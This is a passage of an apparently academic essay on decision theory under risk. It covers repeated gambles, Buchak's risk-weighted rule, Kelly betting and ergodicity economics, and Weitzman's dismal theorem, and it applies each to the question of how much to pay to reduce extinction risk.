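Wilkinson proves results that earlier versions of the argument had only assumed. If a person repeats a choice between two options often enough, both expected utility theory and Buchak's rule will favor repeating the option with the higher expected value. Both will also favor that option if she faces the choice only once but then faces enough other gambles, provided that their spread stays within some limit. The proofs require that the risk function be continuous and that the utility function make her either steadily more or steadily less willing to take a given gamble as she gets richer.

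"Often enough" can mean very often. Wilkinson returns to the choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and taking a 1% chance of curing 101 people:

| Attitude to risk | Repetitions needed before the gamble is better |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 |
| Square-root utility | Just over 2,540 |
| Logarithmic utility | About 5,060 |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | About 321,000 |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p⁴ | About 1,070,000 |
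| Exponential utility | No number is enough |

Wilkinson gives much lower figures for the two versions of Buchak's rule, 11 repetitions with p² and 55 with p⁴, but they do not follow from the formula. After 11 repetitions with p², the gambles are worth about 1.1 cures and the certain option is worth 11. Because p² is the chance that two independent tries both reach a given level, this version of the rule values a gamble at the average of the worse of two tries. After n repetitions the gambles cure 1.01n people on average, with a standard deviation of about 10√n, and the worse of two tries falls short of that average by about 5.7√n. This shortfall outweighs the gambles' advantage of 0.01n over the certain option until n reaches about 321,000, which would take almost 880 years at one choice a day.

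Samuelson's bet needs only three repetitions because its odds are so generous. The long-run argument is much weaker for gambles that rarely pay off and are only slightly favorable on average.

The table also shows one of Wilkinson's exceptions. With an exponential utility function, a person is equally willing to take a given gamble however much she has already won or lost, so repetition never changes her mind. Zhao regards such people as extraordinarily risk-averse. One such person would rather lose $50 for certain than face a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of losing $100. But that example uses a very steep curve, and a flatter exponential would look reasonable over the range of outcomes in an ordinary life.

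Wilkinson's other exceptions apply to people with moderate attitudes too. Some choices have stakes so high that no number of later gambles can outweigh a person's caution about them. Some decisions are also rare, such as Truman's decision to use atomic bombs. People who are not resolute may return to caution when they have few decisions left. If two options have equal expected value, a cautious person will keep preferring the safer one however many times the choice is repeated.

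A possible final catastrophe falls under several of these exceptions. The stakes are enormous, choices about it may be rare, and no decisions would follow it. In the worked case, the caution in r(p) = p² adds 0.59 units to the value of halving the risk. Removing nine tenths of that increase would take more than 100,000 later coin tosses, each for either nothing or two years of consumption. The tosses would also have to keep paying out after everyone had died, which is impossible.

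### A loss that cancels the later gambles

The theorems add the result of one choice to the results of all the others. Extinction does not fit this arrangement, because it prevents the later gambles from happening. Suppose people survive the decade with probability p and then face a series of gambles with a total value of T, which cannot be negative. For any level above zero, the chance of reaching it is p times the chance that T reaches it. With r(p) = p², the value of the whole prospect is therefore:

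REU = p² × REU(T)

Under the conditions Wilkinson sets out, a longer series of gambles brings REU(T) closer to the expected value of T, but it does not change the p² that multiplies REU(T). If T is worth 120, the worked case gives the same results as before. Repetition therefore averages out caution about ordinary gambles in the futures where people survive, but leaves caution about survival itself unchanged.

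Repeating a risk does not justify using expected value if one loss ends the sequence. A gambler might have a 99% chance of winning $1 in each round, but otherwise lose all her winnings and have to stop. Over a hundred rounds her expected total is $36.60, but she will finish with either $100 or nothing, and nothing is more likely. More rounds increase the chance that she finishes with nothing. Bets that multiply a person's wealth raise a related problem, which growth-rate rules try to solve.

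### Uncertainty about everything else

A related argument relies on stochastic dominance and doesn't assume a series of choices. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Almost every theory of rational choice, including Buchak's, rules out choosing dominated options.

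Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows how uncertainty about unrelated matters can create dominance. A gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death does not by itself dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss. This can change if the chooser cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what the rest of it will be. For any given level of total value, the gamble can lift the total to that level if the rest of the world would fall up to two lives short, and can pull the total below it if the rest would exceed it by less than one life. When the uncertainty is wide and smooth, the first situation is nearly twice as likely as the second. The gamble then gives a better chance than doing nothing of reaching each level, so even a very cautious person should take it.

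The uncertainty need not be very large when the stakes are small. Suppose Tarsney's chooser is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of some middle value, and gives more extreme values exponentially shrinking probabilities. If a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death, its chance of saving two lives must exceed 25% for it to have a higher expected value than declining, and only about 25.2% for it to dominate.

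Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently found that background risk can create dominance. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, calculate how much background risk is needed. Taking an even bet to win $11 or lose $10 dominates refusing it once a person's wealth carries an independent risk with a standard deviation of about $200. For a bet to win $1,100 or lose $1,000, the required standard deviation is about $20,000. Shares worth $100,000 can easily gain or lose $1,000 in a day, so many investors already carry enough risk for the smaller bet. Yet in an earlier survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of clients at a US bank, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, rejected a hypothetical bet to win $550 or lose $500, probably because they judged it in isolation.

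By the same method, the programme in the worked case would dominate doing nothing if uncertainty about everything else had exponential tails and a standard deviation of about 60 units (half the value of survival). Anyone who rejects dominated options would then have to support the programme, whatever their attitude to risk. But this result holds only if everything else would be worth the same whether or not humanity died out.

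Tarsney imagines Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, choosing between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then adds a box that will later give Methuselah a random number of happy or unhappy years, possibly a very large one, and the gamble now dominates. But it would no longer dominate if losing it killed him before the box opened, because his chance of a happy life would be about 5% if he gambled and 50% if he did not.

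For a government, or for anyone who cares mainly about people on Earth, extinction works like this altered gamble. Their other uncertainties concern harvests, elections, discoveries and the results of later decisions, and extinction would end all of these. Tarsney instead considers someone who wants to maximize the total value of the universe. Nobody knows an upper limit on the number of galaxies or the minds in them, so this person is vastly uncertain about that total, and almost all of the uncertainty concerns places that events on Earth will never affect.

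Even the outcomes for distant minds may not be fully independent of ours. If civilizations tend to destroy themselves for similar reasons, evidence that humanity is in danger is also evidence that others are. Similarly, someone who changes her view of how much value a conscious life contains would have to revise her estimates for Earth and other planets together. The argument can still succeed if enough independent uncertainty remains after accounting for these shared factors. That seems plausible for someone who cares about the whole universe, but it is hard to verify.

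### One policy for many agents or worlds

A choice about extinction could also belong to a series of choices made by different people. Zhao suggests that each person should follow the rule that would give the best prospect if everyone followed it. This works well for disease officials in different cities, whose results are independent. Zhao acknowledges that it would not work if a single coin toss decided all the results. It also would not work for laboratories that each risk releasing a pathogen that kills everyone, because a single release would be a loss for all of them.

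Separate worlds would avoid this problem. Someone responsible for 10,000 planets that each faced the worked case independently would lose about 100 planets without the programme and about 50 with it. Under r(p) = p², the programme would be worth 0.42 units per planet after its cost, close to the 0.40 that expected value gives and far below the 0.99 for a single planet. With about a hundred planets, even someone who fears making no difference would favour the programme.

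However, people on one planet gain nothing from the survival of the other planets unless they care about the people there. If the other planets are only a way of picturing what a 1% chance means, nobody receives the average result. Anyone who still asks people to choose by that average is assuming that they should go by expected value, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Repetition therefore gives people good reason to follow expected value, at least approximately, when they face many separate risks with limited losses and reasonably good odds. It may also give that reason to someone deciding about extinction risks if they value distant minds as much as people on Earth. It does not show that everyone else should give up extra caution about extinction. A person who uses r(p) = p² can follow expected value almost exactly for most everyday risks and still pay extra to reduce a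 small risk of extinction. To persuade her not to pay extra, a defender of expected value would need an argument other than repetition, such as the sure-thing principle.

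## Growth-rate rules: Kelly betting and ergodicity economics

The long-run argument for expected value assumes that the results of separate gambles add together. Investment returns multiply instead, because someone who loses 40% this year has less money to invest next year. A bet with a favorable average return can then impoverish nearly everyone who keeps taking it. Growth-rate rules rank options by how fast one person's wealth would grow if the same choice came up repeatedly. They give a reason never to stake everything, regardless of anyone's attitude to risk, which makes them look promising for decisions about catastrophe.

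### A coin that enriches only the average

In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) reuse the standard example of a fair coin that multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100 and plays twice ends up with $225, $90, $90 or $36, each equally likely. The average is $110.25, even though three of the four outcomes are losses.

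One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 0.9. If a player throws equal numbers of each, her wealth therefore shrinks by a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, or about 5%. Since the share of heads tends toward one half, almost every player's wealth eventually shrinks at about this rate. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is 131 times the starting amount, but median wealth is half a percent of it, and only 14% of players are ahead. After 1,000 rounds, about 1 player in 7,000 is ahead.

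A few very lucky players account for the high average. More than half of the expected wealth after 100 rounds belongs to the roughly 1 in 62,000 players who throw at least 71 heads. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* (Robson, Samuelson and Steiner, 2023) shows that random growth of this kind eventually leaves nearly all wealth with people who had one particular, very unlikely pattern of luck.

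Players can get closer to the average by pooling their money. Two players who toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round typically lose only 0.2% a round, and three who do so gain 1.6%. Splitting the money makes no difference if a single coin decides the result for all of them, as is the case with extinction.

### The Kelly stake

A gambler who cannot pool her bets can still stake less. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much less. Suppose she stakes a share f of her wealth in every round. With probability p she wins b dollars for each dollar staked, and with probability q = 1 − p she loses the stake. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + bf and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds the share of wins approaches p, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per round by

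g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth in one round. It peaks where its slope is zero, that is, where pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f* = p − q/b

For an even-money bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the Kelly stake is 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% of wealth. With the coin that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6, a player who stakes a share f of her wealth multiplies her total wealth by 1 + 0.5f or 1 − 0.4f each round. Her typical growth rate peaks at 0.62% a round when f = 25%. The rate falls to zero at f = 50%, and above that her wealth typically shrinks, even though her expected wealth keeps rising with the stake.

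The same approach applies to shares. In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) derives the growth-optimal fraction of wealth to hold in a risky asset as (μ − r)/σ², where μ is the asset's expected return, r the safe return and σ the volatility. For an investor with constant relative risk aversion γ, the best fraction is (μ − r)/(γσ²), so the two agree when γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. If shares return 5 percentage points more than cash, with a volatility of 20%, the Kelly investor borrows to hold 125% of her wealth in shares, while an investor with γ = 2 holds 62.5%.

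### What Peters and colleagues claim beyond Kelly

The physicist Ole Peters and several colleagues think that the mathematics behind Kelly's rule for gamblers reveals a mistake in the foundations of economics. They call their program ergodicity economics. A random quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its expected value. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) argue that an expected value matters to an individual only if the quantity is ergodic or she belongs to a large group that shares its resources, because otherwise it averages over possible outcomes she will never experience.

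Wealth is not ergodic under either kind of repetition. When gambles add to wealth, the change in wealth per round is ergodic, and maximizing its expected value gives the fastest growth over time. When gambles multiply wealth, the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic instead. On this view, the logarithm describes how money grows, not how much pleasure a rich person gets from another dollar. Someone who lives on wages and has no savings should be close to risk-neutral, while someone who lives on investments should follow the Kelly rule.

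Peters and Adamou extend this beyond the two familiar cases by looking for an "ergodicity transformation", a function of wealth whose changes have the same distribution at every level of wealth. If the typical size of random shocks at wealth x is b(x), the function's slope must be proportional to 1/b(x). The function is therefore linear when shocks have constant size, logarithmic when they are proportional to wealth, and a square root when they are proportional to the square root of wealth. Some processes have no such function, because the drift of wealth must also satisfy a consistency condition. Maximizing expected utility is the same as maximizing long-run growth when the utility function is this transformation. The rule therefore matches logarithmic utility when wealth changes multiplicatively, but not when it changes additively.

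They also say that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility" and that, except where the two functions match, such people are guaranteed to lose utility over time. This is true of a risk-neutral person who stakes everything on the coin, but it is too strong as a general claim. Someone with γ = 2 would stake about 12% of her wealth on each toss and would typically grow richer by 0.47% a round, though more slowly than a Kelly bettor.

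### The Copenhagen experiments

The theory predicts that a person's apparent risk aversion, γ, should be 0 when gambles add to or subtract from her wealth and 1 when they multiply it. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this on 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen. On each of two days, participants received 1,000 kroner (about $155) and watched nine abstract images change their wealth. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, each with an equal chance of landing on either of two images. They did not see the results as they played. At the end of the day, the experimenters applied ten of the chosen gambles, picked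 at random, and paid out real money.

In a preprint of the study (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019), estimated risk aversion was on average 1.0 higher on the multiplicative day than on the additive day, as predicted. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. A simpler test was less favorable to the theory. In 25 of the 312 choices, people with linear and logarithmic utility would choose differently. In those cases, participants made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, but they split almost evenly on the additive day, although the theory predicts a lean toward the linear choice.

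Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity*, found that time pressure pushed people toward the growth-maximizing choice under multiplicative gambles and had no effect under additive ones. The largest test so far is *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, by Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), who preregistered their design and analyzed 58 people. This time participants could always see their wealth on the screen, and every choice changed it immediately. Estimated risk aversion was 0.10 in the additive session and 1.06 in the multiplicative one, and was higher in the multiplicative session for every participant. People who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other, so personality still mattered, though much less than the type of gamble. Skjold and colleagues cite an earlier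 betting game, by Haghani and Dewey, in which the Kelly stake was 20% and players staked about 15% on average.

The replication makes the basic effect hard to dismiss, although it is not independent, since its authors include Peters and Oliver Hulme, who led the original work. The effect is harder to interpret. Both studies compare the growth rule with a version of expected utility theory that applies one fixed utility function to each gamble separately. In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) object that participants in the original study received only a final payout, so the theory should apply to that payout. Someone with fixed logarithmic utility over her final payout would also look less cautious in a long additive series, because her winnings would make each new gamble small by comparison. Doctor and colleagues also suggest that the effect could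 arise because repeated multiplication is harder to work out in one's head, and people are more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. Displaying wealth on the screen should have reduced that problem.

The experiments show how people bet when the worst image in a multiplicative session takes away a little over half of their points. No participant faced a loss that would have ended the game.

### The economists' objections

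Paul Samuelson attacked Kelly's rule in the 1970s. He accepted that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a different plan, if both play long enough, but he denied that everyone should therefore bet like Kelly. A risk-neutral person also cares about the size of her rare wins, so the full stake on the coin is best for her over 10 rounds and over 10,000. A person with γ = 2 cares more about the bad runs and prefers a 12% stake at every horizon. In 1974, Samuelson and Robert Merton warned against the "hope that one can replace an arbitrary utility function" with the logarithm by appealing to the law of large numbers. Peters and colleagues would reply that a person lives through only one sequence of events. This seems a good reason to care about the typical sequence, but it doesn't show that she must ignore the others when she doesn't know which one she will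 get.

Doctor and colleagues add that expected utility already applies to a single choice, so nobody has to experience the average. They also offer a counterexample. Someone has $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two processes:

- Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in every round, for certain.
- Process B multiplies it by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000.

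She ends with a thousandth of a cent under A, but has a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million under B. A still has the higher growth rate, because the expected change in wealth per round, measured in powers of ten, is −3 under A and 0.9999 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19, under B.

Ranking A first is no more sensible over a long run than over three rounds, so it doesn't help to reply that growth rates describe long runs. The disaster in B takes about 7,000 rounds to become more likely than not, and by then A has left her with far less than an atom's worth of gold. In the long run both options leave her with nothing, and the growth rate only ranks the ways of getting there. The example counts just as much against expected logarithmic utility, which also ranks A first. Both rules fail because the logarithm lets an already worthless fortune get worse without limit, and that flaw becomes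 serious when the outcome is extinction.

The exchange continued in *Econ Journal Watch*. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) called ergodicity economics traditional growth optimization with "a new metaphysical justification" and argued that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and nine colleagues (2023) answered in the same issue. They took the criticism to be that ergodicity economics works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and replied that uncertainty is large in the settings they study. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) said that the eleven had misread them and that their own criticism stood.

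Part of this disagreement comes from measuring uncertainty in two ways. With the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, the standard deviation of a player's average growth rate (in logarithms) falls from 4.6 percentage points after 100 rounds to 0.46 after 10,000. Meanwhile, the spread of her final wealth keeps increasing. One standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides her wealth by about 100 after 100 rounds, and by a twenty-digit number after 10,000. Her growth rate becomes nearly certain, but the amount of money she can spend does not. Hulme and colleagues are right that plenty of uncertainty remains, but that helps the critics, because a person still needs some attitude to it.

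Toda argues that ergodicity economics is untestable and incomplete. He asks what it recommends to someone who lives for three periods, earns an uncertain income and must decide how much to consume and how to invest, which is a routine problem for a graduate student in economics. The theory does seem testable, since the Copenhagen experiments could have contradicted it. Although Peters and Adamou now cover many more kinds of growth, the theory is still incomplete because their general result deals only with wealth and doesn't address when to consume it.

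### Why unlikely histories drive expected utility

Paul Samuelson argued mostly from examples. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) turns Paul Samuelson's criticism into a general result. It shows that someone who maximizes expected utility over a long period of multiplicative growth is, with few exceptions, guided by histories that will almost certainly not happen.

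The coin shows why. Over T rounds, a history with a share s of heads multiplies wealth by exp(rT), where r = s ln 1.5 + (1 − s) ln 0.6. The chance of such a history shrinks roughly as exp(−IT), where I measures how far s is from one half. Its contribution to expected wealth is therefore about exp((r − I)T), and as T grows, the history with the largest r − I outweighs all the others combined. That happens at 71% heads, where r is 0.144 and I is 0.095. The difference, 0.049, is the logarithm of 1.05, which is the familiar 5% growth of the average. Other degrees of risk aversion pick out other histories. In this table the middle columns assume that the player stakes everything:

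| Risk aversion γ | Share of heads that dominates expected utility | Steady growth per round that would be equally good | Best share of wealth to stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 71% | +5% | 100% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | −5% | 25% |
| 2 | 29% | −14% | 12% |

Only an investor with logarithmic utility optimizes for the typical history. Someone with γ = 2 who knows that a coin is fair bets as a Kelly bettor would if it landed heads 47% of the time. More generally, Eden and colleagues prove that every long-horizon CRRA investor holds a Kelly portfolio for some distorted set of probabilities. The distortion overweights good outcomes when γ is below 1 and bad outcomes when it is above 1. These results don't require fat-tailed shocks, because compounding alone can make rare histories extreme.

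An investor with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) and a long enough horizon would not give up any fixed part of her growth rate, however small, for a perfect forecast of how many good and bad years lie ahead. She has already tailored her plan to the one history that dominates her expected utility, so doing better in the others adds too little to matter.

Eden and colleagues also consider an investor who is close to risk-neutral when rich but deeply fears poverty. Each year a stock returns 10% with probability 95% and otherwise loses 80%, while cash always loses 3%. A purely risk-neutral investor would hold only the stock, which almost never leads to ruin over a long period. The investor who fears poverty keeps 13% in cash. Someone who observed only typical markets would see her grow steadily richer and could not explain her caution, because the histories she fears never appear in the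 data.

They take no position on whether people should choose in this way, and they suggest that expected utility may be implausible when applied over very long horizons. Their result weakens the hope that a long future would make expected utility and long-run growth agree. They mention population growth as an application, where ruin means extinction. However, every shock in their model multiplies the population by a positive number, and extinction requires multiplying it by zero, so the modelled population can shrink toward zero but can always recover.

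### What the rule does with ruin

A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. She never stakes her whole fortune on a bet she might lose, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is excellent advice when she can decline the bet, but it doesn't help when every option carries some chance of ruin. In the worked case, the rule cannot rank a 1% chance of total catastrophe against a 0.5% chance, because both have an expected logarithm of minus infinity.

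Returning to the definition of growth over time doesn't solve the problem. Peters and Adamou's basic test ranks one process above another if it will almost certainly be ahead after a long enough time. Suppose one civilization faces a 1% risk of extinction every decade and another pays to keep its risk at 0.5%. After a thousand decades, the second is about 150 times as likely to be alive, but its chance of survival is still only 0.7%. Both are almost certainly extinct, so neither is ahead. Measuring growth only among survivors would be worse, because reducing the risk costs money and does nothing for the growth of a civilization that survives anyway. Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge a limit of this kind when they mention a bet on a coin toss after which the player will drop dead: "Our methods are not developed for such a-typical cases."

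The rule does give an answer if catastrophe leaves something behind. Treat each decade as one round, and let catastrophe multiply resources by a share e. The programme multiplies them by 0.98 whether or not catastrophe comes. The expected change in the logarithm of resources is then

- without the programme: 0.01 × ln e
- with the programme: ln 0.98 + 0.005 × ln e

The programme is better if ln 0.98 + 0.005 × ln e > 0.01 × ln e. Subtracting 0.005 × ln e from both sides and dividing by 0.005 gives

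ln e < ln 0.98 / 0.005 = −4.04, so e < 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0176

The rule therefore funds the programme only if catastrophe would leave less than about 1.8% of resources. By the same algebra, the largest share of resources worth paying is 1 − e^0.005. If people are the resource and eight billion are alive today, this gives:

| Survivors | Largest share of resources worth paying to halve the risk |
|---|---|
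| 800 million (10%) | 1.1% |
| 80 million (1%) | 2.3% |
| 8,000 (one in a million) | 6.7% |
| One person | 10.8% |
| Nobody | No answer |

Going from 8,000 survivors to one raises the amount by about four percentage points, and the formula breaks down at zero survivors. It's hard to see why the difference between one survivor and none should matter so much more than the difference between one and 8,000, when a single survivor could not rebuild anything. The numbers near the bottom of the table come from the shape of the logarithm close to zero, which no evidence about growth supports.

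The threshold of 1.8% also depends on what counts as resources. The calculation assumes that the 2% cost permanently shrinks the base from which later growth compounds. In the worked case, however, the programme costs a sixth of a percent of the value of the future. If the logarithm applies to that total, the rule supports funding the programme whenever catastrophe would leave less than about 72% of the future's value, compared with 67% under expected value. Applying a growth rule to catastrophe therefore requires deciding which quantity compounds, and that choice can change the threshold by a factor of forty.

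### The geometric mean of moral value

Someone could apply the same rule to the moral value of the whole world instead of to wealth. She would then maximize the geometric mean of value, which is calculated by raising each possible value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. For example, an even chance of 1 or 4 has a geometric mean of 2 and an arithmetic mean of 2.5. Maximizing the geometric mean is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm, so she would never accept a chance of total loss in exchange for a chance of a much better world if she had a safe alternative.

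Unlike expected utility, the proposal needs a value scale with a true zero, because adding the same amount to every outcome can change which option ranks higher. A certain 2.2 beats an even chance of 1 or 4, which has a geometric mean of 2. Adding 10 to every outcome makes the gamble win, with a geometric mean of 12.4 against 12.2. If some futures are worse than nothing, their values are negative and the geometric mean may be undefined.

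Even a reasonable choice of zero can change the advice. If moral value covers all of history, extinction does not reduce it to zero, because the past has already happened. In the worked case, if the past is worth 12 units, a tenth as much as the future, the geometric mean supports paying up to 15% of income for ten years to halve the risk. The limit is 8.3% if the past is worth as much as the future, and it falls to the 6% that expected value gives if the past is worth far more. But the value of the past should not affect how much people pay to prevent extinction.

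The argument for Kelly betting also does not support this proposal. A gambler should evaluate bets by the logarithm of her wealth because she reinvests what she wins. But if the good in one life adds to the good in others, Peters and Adamou's own criterion recommends a linear function of moral value. The geometric mean might still suit cases where value compounds, such as the size of a growing population.

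### Double or nothing with the world

In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried accepted, provided that the two worlds would not interact, and did not object to playing repeatedly. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%. After ten bets, the expected value is up by 22%, and the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840. Adding one more bet to any fixed number always raises the expected value, so someone who maximizes expected value at each step will never stop. But never stopping has the lowest expected value of any plan, because it destroys everything with probability 1.

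Kelly's formula gives a gambler with these odds a sensible stake of 51% − 49% = 2% of her wealth. Someone in charge of a hundred separate planets could follow it by risking two at a time, and her number of planets would grow by about 0.02% a round. Someone with only one planet has to risk all of it or none. Maximizing the geometric mean would then mean refusing the bet, but it would also mean refusing a bet with a 99.9999% chance of doubling the world, if refusing were perfectly safe.

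Putting a ceiling on value still leaves a high risk of losing everything. If nothing beyond 100 Earths adds value, someone who maximizes expected value will stop at 64 Earths, because a 51% chance of reaching the ceiling is worth only 51. She has a 1.8% chance of winning the six bets in a row needed to reach 64. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² works better at these odds. Under it, the first bet is worth 2 × 0.51² = 0.52 Earths, so someone who follows the rule refuses it. But she accepts any such bet with a chance of success above 71%, and she values a plan of n bets at (2p²)ⁿ Earths. At 75% that value rises with every additional bet, so without a ceiling she too would always want to play once more.

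## Tiny probabilities and fat-tailed losses

Playing double or nothing with the world is reckless because the chance of losing is so large. Expected utility can also give strange advice when the chance is tiny. If outcomes become more extreme faster than they become rarer, the expected utility depends mostly on the most extreme ones. Economists encountered this problem with losses, mainly in work on climate change, while philosophers encountered it in cases where someone gives up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

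### Fat tails

Extreme outcomes become rare very quickly under a normal distribution. In a fat tail, their probability shrinks only as a power of their size. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) compares the normal distribution with a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³. The probability of an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.13% under the normal distribution and 1.5% under the Pareto distribution.

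Hurricane Patricia in 2015 beat the previous record for low central pressure by only 1.1%, which suggests that hurricane intensity has a thin tail. Hurricane damage seems to have a fat tail. Katrina has done the most damage since 1980, 10% more than the next hurricane, which did 44% more than the third. When the tail is fat, the worst disaster so far is a poor guide to how bad the next record will be.

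### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, asked how much present consumption people should give up for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in a century or two. The argument runs as follows:

1. Present consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, which is uncertain. Growth between the two periods is Y = ln C.
2. People have CRRA utility with coefficient γ, so an extra unit is worth C^(−γ) to them in the future. Its price today is β × E[e^(−γY)], where E is the expected value and β is a discount factor.
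3. If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is β × exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2), which is finite.
4. In practice people don't know s and must estimate it from n past observations. If they start with no view about its size, averaging over its possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution. The tail of that distribution is fat, and shrinks only as |y|^−(n+1).
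5. As y falls toward minus infinity, e^(−γy) grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power. Their product grows without limit, so the price is infinite.

More observations make the tail thinner, but the price remains infinite for any finite number of them. Weitzman called this result the Dismal Theorem. It does not depend on the normal distribution, because an unknown scale fattens the tail of almost any distribution in the same way. The underlying difficulty is that a finite sample contains few or no examples of the worst disasters, so it cannot show how quickly disasters become rarer as they become more severe.

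Weitzman applied the theorem to climate by letting the unknown scale stand in for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Drawing on eighteen studies, he estimated a roughly 2% chance that it exceeds 8°C. Economists were then arguing about how heavily to discount the future, and the theorem suggested that the tail could matter more than the discount rate. He listed pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems" among the other disasters that might call for the same treatment.

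### A finite value for civilization

Weitzman did not conclude that people should pay an infinite price. The proposed remedy is a floor D on consumption, below which people die and utility stops falling. The floor depends on how much they would pay to avoid dying. Let λ be the rate at which they trade consumption against the risk of catastrophe, measured in multiples of a person's present consumption. It resembles the value of a statistical life, but applies to civilization as a whole. Then

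D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

With γ = 2 and λ = 100, a rough figure for an individual life, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. This floor makes the price of a sure unit finite, but the price rises without limit as λ increases.

How much λ matters depends on how much people already know. Suppose γ = 2, there is no discounting, consumption should grow about 2.7-fold (μ = 1), and past observations have a standard deviation of 0.3. If people knew that 0.3 was the true value of s, a sure unit of future consumption would cost 0.16 units today. If they have to estimate s, the prices are:

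| Value of civilization, λ | Floor on consumption | Price with 3 observations | Price with 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 16 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | One millionth | 1.1 million | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | One billionth | 220 billion | 960 |

With ten observations, the price barely changes until the floor is close to a millionth of present consumption, which is too little for anyone to survive on. In that case, the infinity in the theorem comes from outcomes that make no physical sense. With three observations, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the price by 16. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to ordinary cost-benefit analysis only where evidence is scarce, as it is for an unprecedented catastrophe.

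Choosing λ is an ethical problem as well as a statistical one. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, asks whether the value of civilization is just the sum of the statistical lives in it or something more. Frank also reports estimates by the economist Simon Dietz, who avoided choosing λ by assuming that climate change could destroy at most 99% of consumption. If emissions continued unchecked, Dietz's average estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $445 with very little discounting and $346 with more. If the world stabilized greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, the estimates were $378 and $224. Discounting still made a large difference, so the extreme outcomes did not outweigh every other factor.

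### Nordhaus's asteroid

The economist William Nordhaus, the theorem's main critic, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that its conditions are too restrictive to cover many kinds of uncertainty. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) illustrates the problem with the utility function. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With CRRA utility and γ above 1, zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, so people should pay to deflect the asteroid whether the chance of impact is 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻²⁰ or 10 to the power of minus a million.

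Nobody would accept this advice. With a finite value for survival, the answer depends on the probability, as it should. If survival is worth 120 years of consumption, as in the worked case, spending $10 trillion (about a tenth of a year's world income) to deflect the asteroid is worthwhile only when the chance of impact exceeds 0.1/120, or 1 in 1,200.

Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail does not always make the expected loss infinite. If the probability density of consumption falls as c^k when c approaches zero, expected utility is finite as long as γ is less than k + 2. It is finite when k = 1.5 and γ = 2.5, for example, but not when k = 1 and γ = 3.5. Weitzman's tail is much fatter than either of these because it applies to the logarithm of consumption. Falling from a thousandth of present consumption to a millionth only doubles the size of the logarithm, so the probability falls far more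 slowly than consumption does.

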